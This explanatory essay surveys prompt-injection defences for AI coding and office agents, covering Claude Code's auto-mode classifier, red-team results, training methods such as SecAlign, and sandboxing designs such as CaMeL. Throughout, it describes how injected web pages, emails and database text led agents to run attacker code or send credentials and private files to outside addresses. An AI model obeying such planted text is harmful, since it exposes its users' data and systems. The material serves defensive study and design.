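Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study using Claude Code in a prepared environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

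Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. Anthropic's published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
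|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester as a second reviewer after auto mode would have stopped six more commands, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught the 116 commands that auto mode missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about sixteen of them. A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the testers and auto mode seem to have made some of the same ones. Perhaps the commands that got past the model also looked the most innocent to people.

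The study is an imperfect guide to real work. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the research. But bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between 14% and 89%, and the decline over a session would be expected from approval fatigue.

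Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model re-examine sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

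Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the study's main finding and wrote that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. Unlike the study, he distinguished between an agent doing damage by accident, such as clearing the wrong database, and an agent doing damage at an attacker's direction. He worried more about the attacker. None of the testers' commands had been designed to get past auto mode.

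### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that these attacks were built to find failures, so the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use. The improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared, but the retest doesn't show what Apollo would have found in a fresh search against the new version.

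Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. In each scenario, a third party had planted text meant to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

Auto mode contributed little to that result. With it switched off and no other safeguard added, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop.

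The results for OpenAI's competing product are more informative about what a reviewer adds. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's programming agent Codex with full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Codex's reviewing model switched on, 5.83% did. The reviewer therefore stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but roughly forty of the 720 still succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

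The designers had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Every model in the published results therefore faced attacks prepared for a different model, and no attacker could practise on the model being tested. The test also excluded the extra protections in both companies' browser extensions. Ten runs of the same scenario also reveal less than ten different scenarios would.

Some Anthropic employees drew a stronger conclusion. At a conference in the summer, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked on Twitter that the August post should have announced the defeat of the lethal trifecta. Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He wondered how any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious software package if a project's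 ordinary-looking instructions told the agent to use it.

### Rehberger's result

Less than three weeks after the August post, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a web page could get Claude Code, with auto mode on, to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a post by the security vendor Gridinsoft, cautions that this was a demonstration of five runs under controlled conditions. The runs show that the attack was possible, but the percentage is a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary user.

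The reviewer also made one failure worse. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs, Claude noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once, but here it protected the attacker's program.

Willison first presented the finding as a failure to protect against prompt injection. Three days later he added a correction from the commenter hyperpape, who had pointed out that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and suggested calling it a "confused environment attack", because the harm came from the agent's surroundings. He was right to change the label, by the usual definition of prompt injection.

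The label affects how to read the earlier test, in which Trajectory Labs measured whether planted text could turn an agent against its user's instructions. Its zero and Rehberger's 80% can therefore both be accurate. The distinction matters less to the person whose computer ran the code. A model or a person checking whether each action fits the user's request can approve a series of steps that look reasonable but end badly.

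Anthropic responded that the behaviour was "working as designed", in Constantin's summary, and closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. In its view, auto mode is a best-effort classifier that isn't meant to withstand a determined multi-step attack, and the real security boundary has to come from isolating the agent and controlling its network connections. Rehberger also recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the computer), and Willison agreed with him.

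### A better reviewer and a security boundary

By the end of August, the critics and the company disagreed less than their headlines suggested, since both accepted that a model reviews an agent's actions more reliably than a tired person does. The tester study is good evidence for this, and it is directly relevant to anyone choosing between auto mode and a stream of permission requests. It is weaker evidence against having a careful specialist review three important actions a week, because nobody in the study worked under those conditions.

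A security boundary must hold against someone who knows about it and keeps trying, and a comparison with inattentive people can't show that it does. Anthropic's launch announcement said that auto mode reduces risk without eliminating it, and the company continued to recommend isolated environments. The August post repeats that the feature "does not eliminate risk" and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

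People may treat a better reviewer as the security boundary and loosen their other protections. A programmer who used to run the agent with every check off is safer with auto mode, but one who stops using a sandbox because the August figures look so good may be worse off.

Some features of auto mode make the difference easy to overlook. Anthropic has added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, whatever the user has said, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. The prohibition is absolute, which makes it sound like a deterministic control, but it applies only if a model recognises that a given command would send secrets out.

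## Waiting for better-trained models

An agent needs a reviewer only because it sometimes obeys text from a stranger. Many people see this vulnerability to prompt injection as a weakness of immature models, like the poor arithmetic of early chatbots, and expect training to remove it. A human secretary also has no separate channel for the employer's instructions, yet a competent one doesn't obey every letter that arrives. With enough examples, a model might learn the same judgement.

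Waiting also takes the least effort of the proposals. The developer changes nothing, the agent keeps its permissions, and the application becomes safer when the supplier releases a better model. The evidence for this view became much stronger during 2026.

### How training is meant to help

*Instruction-hierarchy training*, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, teaches a model to rank its sources of instructions. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then web pages and other tool results. The researchers generate conversations in which a lower-ranked source gives an instruction. The model learns to follow the instruction if it is compatible with higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a cooking assistant to reply in Spanish. If they conflict, the model learns to answer as though the lower-ranked instruction were absent.

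StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and imitates a parameterised query. Ordinary software puts the instruction and the data in two marked slots and deletes anything in the data that could pass for a marker. The researchers then train the model on examples in this format. Some examples have an extra instruction in the data slot, and their correct answers don't follow it. The software keeps the slots separate in the prompt, but the model has to learn from training not to follow instructions in the data slot.

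SecAlign, from Berkeley and Meta, uses preference training, which gives a model a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Each prompt *x* contains an injection. The good answer *y*<sub>g</sub> does what the user asked, and the bad answer *y*<sub>b</sub> does what the injection asked. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

*L* = −log σ( β [ log( *π*(*y*<sub>g</sub> | *x*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>g</sub> | *x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*<sub>b</sub> | *x*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>b</sub> | *x*) ) ] )

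Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from the original. *L* shrinks as training makes the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely.

StruQ and SecAlign resisted most of the attacks in their creators' tests, although Nasr and colleagues later broke both with adaptive attacks.

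The largest companies now use automated attackers to produce training examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against GPT-Red, an automated agent that searches for successful attacks, while preserving the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini on successful injections in a similar way. SecurityWeek reports that this training lowered one attack's success rate in an email scenario from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The attack generates many injections and keeps refining the promising ones.

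### 6,000 emails to one assistant

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent called Fiu an email address and invited readers of the Hacker News forum to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on OpenClaw and used Claude Opus 4.6. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. People posed as administrators, auditors and Fiu's future self, and one sent twenty variations in four minutes. By June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, according to Willison, and nobody had extracted the secret.

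The result is good evidence against the old assumption that any clever stranger can manipulate a model in a few tries. Irarrázaval did not choose the attackers, who wrote in several languages and used their own tricks. Willison called the outcome surprising, but said it matched his impression that training had made injections much harder.

The challenge can't show how much training contributed, because Fiu's prompt also contained anti-injection rules. The rules barred it from ever revealing the file, and from running commands, changing its own files or sending data out because of an email. Irarrázaval didn't run the challenge without the rules or try a weaker model with them. He writes that the fifteen-line prompt was enough, but later that the choice of model was probably why nobody succeeded.

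Fiu also had an easier job than a real assistant. Its prompt named the file to protect, whereas private emails have no such label and their owner sometimes wants them forwarded. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping messages that looked like injections. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested an organised security exercise. When someone congratulated it on reaching the top of Hacker News, it replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets, a reply few people would want their assistant to send to a friend.

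Nor do the volunteers' failures put a limit on what a better attacker could do. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate of such attempts is probably below 0.05%, because a rate that high would produce 6,000 straight failures only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0005)<sup>6,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

This limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, and Irarrázaval says most of the attempts were one-off messages. He considers a patient attacker who exchanges twenty emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once.

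VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment in Anthropic's own tests. But when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, the attackers' success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### What the latest system cards report

A *system card* is an AI company's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI both include results in theirs from Gray Swan, which holds public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan tests newer models by replaying attacks that worked in these contests, favouring those that succeeded against several models, so the test is static but uses strong attacks. These attacks try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

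Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra both appeared in early September and report results on nearly the same set of about 1,800 attacks. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in fifteen attempts at a scenario.

| Model | Success within fifteen attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
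| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. The table is only a rough ranking, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards but Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on.

The improvement is recent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test of what was then the most resistant model. Very strong attacks succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Fable 5.1's figure for ten attempts is 0.7%. The two tests used different attacks, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

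OpenAI's internal tests show a similar trend. The share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra. OpenAI used GPT-Red attacks for both the training and this test, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists other attackers. In a separate test, an agent would come across a simulated message board that OpenAI had filled with instructions to do things like disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did.

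Some of the lowest attack success rates are due as much to extra safeguards as to training. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The September card reports tests of Opus 5 on 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in seven scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

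A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to resist as companies train against known methods, so Gray Swan keeps updating its set. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time. The rate for Sol was 20.0%. By September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the rates were 4.8% for Opus 5 and 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, but the rise for both companies' models suggests that the new attacks were harder to resist.

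### Attackers who keep trying

Anthropic warns in its card that static tests can give a false sense of security, and also reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on forty coding scenarios, then had it make 200 attempts at each of those same scenarios. In the September card, Anthropic introduced a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. Probes are the injection detectors that auto mode also uses.

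| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27 of 40) | 90.9% (40 of 40) | 18.2% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.5% (36 of 40) | 15.8% (35 of 40) |

In July Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison quoted. He had good grounds for this at the time. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that a better-trained attacker had succeeded in nine of every ten attempts against the model.

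Anthropic calls the test highly permissive. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each new attempt. The 90.9% is therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but it shows that the rate can be low against one attacker and very high against another.

Fable 5.1's result supports training more strongly than the table suggests. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier diverts some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the stronger test was on that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed an injection. The diverted requests may have included the most dangerous attacks, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. The diversion also complicates the advice to wait, because a customer who chooses the newest model may still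 get an answer from an older one.

In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 2,800 attempts, once in each of two scenarios out of fourteen. This was the setting where Opus 4.6 had been weak.

Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the effect of persistence more directly in *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Their benchmark used three leading models as attackers and three as defenders, including Opus 4.6, in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to fifteen rounds and could change its approach after each reply. Each round was a new conversation for the defender, so it couldn't detect repeated attempts.

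The attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over fifteen rounds. The 8.3% rate was for Opus 4.6, which therefore had a real weakness to persistent attackers despite its near-perfect record on first attempts and its success against mostly one-off emails. Newer models would probably do better, and a system that remembered earlier attempts might have stopped some of the attackers.

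Defenses were weaker in some scenarios than the averages suggest. In one scenario, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the other two defenders. With so few runs per scenario, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be from 36% to 80%, but even 36% is far above its average. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one found alone, so a company that tests with a single automated attacker may miss many working attacks.

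### A security vendor's benchmark

*FrontierBreach* is a late-2026 benchmark from PromptArmor, the security firm that found the Superhuman flaw. It takes long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds injections based on attacks PromptArmor has found in real products. The leaderboard covers 22 models, with five attempts per test case.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
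|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

PromptArmor sells services for managing AI risk, and it designed the benchmark to find attacks that still work on leading models. The percentages therefore show that such attacks exist, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter one. Small differences between models mean little. All the published rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 210, which would mean five successes for Carbon and nine for Argon.

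The results also support people who hope better training will help. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 7.6% between OpenAI's Sol and Astra, and from 91.4% to 33.3% between two versions of xAI's Grok. These are large improvements on a test whose makers had good reason to look for failures.

The order of the models is different from Gray Swan's, where recent Claude models did best. Jain and colleagues found similar disagreement between the scenarios in their own benchmark. The scenarios' rankings of the defenders had an agreement score of only 0.21, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A buyer who picks the top model on one leaderboard may get a model that is best only at resisting that leaderboard's attacks.

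### A learned preference is not an enforced boundary

SecAlign's formula shows why better scores aren't a guarantee. Training makes a model less likely to obey an injection across a set of examples. Unlike a parameterised query, it doesn't rule obedience out, and its effect on wording outside those examples is uncertain.

Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, made a similar argument at a conference in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports Fogel as saying that models have no reliable way to enforce different privileges for the system prompt, the user's request and retrieved content. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that role tags don't provide one.

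The companies have been cautious too. Anthropic reported a major improvement when it released Opus 4.5, but its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". The Decoder noted that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Optimists can reply that a secretary offers no guarantee either, and employers manage. If a model were fooled as rarely as a careful person, many businesses would accept the risk. This is the best answer to the argument from architecture, and it may be enough for low-stakes work. However, a con artist who learns to deceive one secretary has to start again with the next, while millions of users share the same model. An attacker can therefore practise on a private copy of an agent and then use whatever works against everyone else's. Anthropic's card makes a similar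 point about a single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes.

### Which older refutations still hold

Many of the best-known demonstrations no longer reflect how leading models behave. Goodside's translation trick, Willison's panda poem and most of the winning HackAPrompt entries worked on models from 2022 and 2023, often on the first try. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Success rates measured on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or even Opus 4.5 are also out of date for the models that the leading companies now sell. The 6,000 failed emails are evidence against the claim that an amateur can still easily hijack the best models.

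The older results are still a fair warning about other models. In FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded 51.4% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72.9% against Reflection's Beam 1.0, and companies build applications on such models. The objection that an attacker can adapt also still holds despite better training. In the September test, the stronger Shade got at least one attack through in 35 or more of the 40 coding scenarios against every Claude model, even with Anthropic's probes on.

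## Limiting what the agent is able to do

Even the best-trained models sometimes obey an attacker who keeps trying. Most critics of the fixes described so far therefore assume that somebody will fool the model, and they focus on limiting what it can do afterwards. They want deterministic controls to set those limits, as David C, Willison and Rehberger all recommend. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post by the business software company Red Hat, calls this approach damage containment and treats guardrails as at best a safety net for known attacks.

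The simplest such control is a sandbox. A file sandbox lets the agent open only the folders it needs. A network sandbox lets it contact only the addresses on an *allowlist*, a list of permitted items. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, an agent tries to read a programmer's login keys and send them to an outside server. The file sandbox blocks the reading and the network sandbox blocks the sending, regardless of why the agent tried.

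### The lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta is a rule of thumb for deciding what to block. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions and the agent must then be able to read the data and send it out. If the developer removes any one of them, the theft fails even if the model follows every injected instruction.

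Which one to remove often depends on the task. An agent that reviews code from strangers has to read untrusted content, so the UT Austin slides advise running it without access to secrets or without a network connection. An assistant that answers questions about a company's confidential files needs the private data, but may be able to work without access to the open web.

According to Willison, vendors have usually responded to reported data thefts by closing the route the data took, but he warns that the number of such routes is almost limitless. An agent can leak data by calling an outside service, loading an image from an attacker's server or showing a link that the user clicks. People who connect tools from several suppliers can also create a route that none of the suppliers intended and none can close for them.

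Blocking data theft doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. An agent that can't send data out can still delete the user's files or write a false summary, and one with no access to private data can still post spam. In the CV screener example, the hidden line raises the applicant's score without stealing data, so cutting the network connection would not stop it.

Tim Kellogg's version of the rule, which Red Hat describes, covers more of these harms because its third element includes the ability to change anything, as well as to send data out. No agent may combine this element with both untrusted input and access to sensitive systems. Meta's October 2025 guidance sets much the same limit. Some combinations that both versions permit can still be harmful. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can post in public could publish whatever a stranger wants.

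### How CaMeL works

Many ordinary requests need all three parts of the trifecta. Sending Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting involves a private file, notes that may contain other people's text, and an outgoing email. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") for such requests at Google DeepMind, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

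CaMeL builds on the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A second model, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. Software stores the reader's output under labels, so the planner can have "summary 1" displayed without receiving its text.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in his design. Suppose the planner asks the reader to find Bob's address in the meeting notes so that the software can send him a document. An injection in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead, and the software then sends the document there, even though the planner's steps were correct.

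CaMeL deals with this by tracking where every value came from. For example, a user might ask it to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planner sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. In simplified form:

```
message = latest_email()
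address = reader("Which address is Bob's?", message)
send(to=address, text="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It attaches tags to each value, called capabilities, that record the value's sources and who may read it. The email came from outside, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. The address came from the email, so it gets the same tag.

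3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. This policy might always allow reading the latest email, but allow sending only to a trusted recipient. If the address is not one the user already trusts, the software blocks the message or asks the user.

The rule for a value *y* computed from *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> is roughly:

sources(*y*) = sources(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ sources(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

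readers(*y*) = readers(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

A summary that combines a public web page and a confidential memo therefore counts as partly untrusted, and only people allowed to read the memo may receive it. The tags work similarly to Hardy's capabilities, since permission depends on the particular piece of data rather than on everything the agent is allowed to do.

An injection in the email can change the address but cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the planner writes the whole program before the system opens the email. The changed address must then pass the check. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees without adding more AI.

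The guarantees are narrower than they may seem. If the program does one thing when an email mentions a deadline and another when it doesn't, an attacker who controls the email can choose which it does. The attacker can also influence any text the reader produces, so a summary may be false even though it reaches the right person. Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limits the burden of writing policies and the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions, as Claude Code's users did.

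Schulhoff published a harsher criticism and then withdrew it. He had described CaMeL as giving the agent whatever permissions a request seemed to need. If that were right, CaMeL would protect a user who wanted a summary of recent emails, but not one who wanted some of them forwarded, because an agent allowed to both read and send mail could send it to an attacker. On 10 February 2026 he added a note saying that this mischaracterised the original system and that such an attack does not work against it. CaMeL checks each message separately. If the user asks it to forward emails to a chief of staff, the recipient comes from the user, so an injection can't change it. An injection might still affect which emails the reader selects.

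### CaMeL's measured security and cost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which a coordinator hands parts of a job to specialists in email, calendars or files. They adapted the AgentDojo benchmark and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models. The table shows the share of cases in which the agents carried out the attacker's task. The last column gives the results when the researchers also changed how the agents communicate.

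| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these results come from the fixed plan alone. CaMeL greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made almost no difference for the two strongest models, which already resisted nearly every attack. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 as evidence of general resistance.

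They measured how much the protection reduced task completion on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment. With CaMeL in each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending the protection across the team lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Shumailov, who helped create CaMeL, is also an author of this study, but the reported drops are unfavorable to CaMeL.

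Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. A normal agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already written into its program. Sometimes a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

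*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests ten defences and five models against an adaptive automated attacker, which rewrites each injection up to six times, knowing only how often earlier versions succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, its success rate against the PIGuard classifier was 28%, although the benchmark's standard attack had never got past it. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest fall in completed tasks on four of the five models.

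Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker against a system that tracks where data came from, provided the system's policies are correct. The interpreter must also be correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby, Gordon and Sands, who found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. If an untrusted value determines whether the program changes another value, that other value may keep its trusted tag.

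The tests on teams of agents showed another gap. In one test, the user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, and the database contained an injection. The coordinator never saw the injected text, but its program inserted the resulting summary into the instruction for the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though every agent was running CaMeL and kept to its own plan.

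Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. If agents can freely build instructions for one another out of tool results, and any tool returns untrusted data, at least one user request will let that data affect the team's plan. They fix this by sending instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the data never reaches the receiving planner. This separation explains the zeros in the table's last column.

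### Six design patterns

CaMeL is complex, and many applications can use something simpler. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
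|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choose a listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
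| Dual LLM | A planner acts without seeing untrusted text, and a reader without tools processes it | Change the values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL, and software runs it | Change text that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, which uses those words |

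The map-reduce pattern suits the CV screener, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list résumé screening among its uses. A separate copy of the model reads each CV and returns only a score. The hidden line in one CV can no longer lower a rival's score or make the software send an email, though it may still raise its author's score.

Context minimisation protects against dishonest users, which most of the other patterns don't do. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to produce a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search. The software then removes the customer's message, so the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

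Restricting answers to fixed types, such as a number or a yes or no, leaves out context that the next step may need. Red Hat reports that agents built this way sometimes complete fewer tasks as a result. It adds that developers have to design the restrictions separately for each application, so a platform can't easily supply them to everyone.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a version of this approach called Lockdown Mode, which users can turn on themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced it in February 2026 as a setting for people at higher risk. In June, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Help* that it was reaching personal accounts, including free ones, and that it looked really good to him.

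Lockdown Mode removes the third part of the trifecta as far as it can. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can then read only stored copies of web pages. A live visit sends a request to the site, and an attacker who runs the site can collect any data in that request. The setting also switches off agent mode, file downloads for analysis, and Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network.

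OpenAI acknowledges that, with the setting on, injections can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong. It also says the setting does not affect ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, or network access in Codex. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't escape, and names connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

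The apps deserve the most attention from companies. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live connections to outside services where they conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators must choose which to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid any action whose result an attacker might be able to see, since even a posted comment can leak data.

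### Limits with gaps

Deterministic controls fail too, and several products have shipped with allowlists that let stolen data through. Google's programming tool Antigravity had a list of websites that its browsing agent could visit, but the default list included a service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how an injection in an online guide made the agent send credentials and private code to such an address. A default setting should also have stopped the agent from reading the credentials file, but it restricted only one of the agent's two ways of reading files.

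Google had warned users about data theft when they first opened the program. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew of the risk, and published without first reporting the flaw privately.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a similar gap in January 2026. It could contact only a short list of domains, but one was Anthropic's API, where any customer can store files. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that an injection could therefore make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after the product's release. The Superhuman leak also happened because a trusted domain accepted data from strangers.

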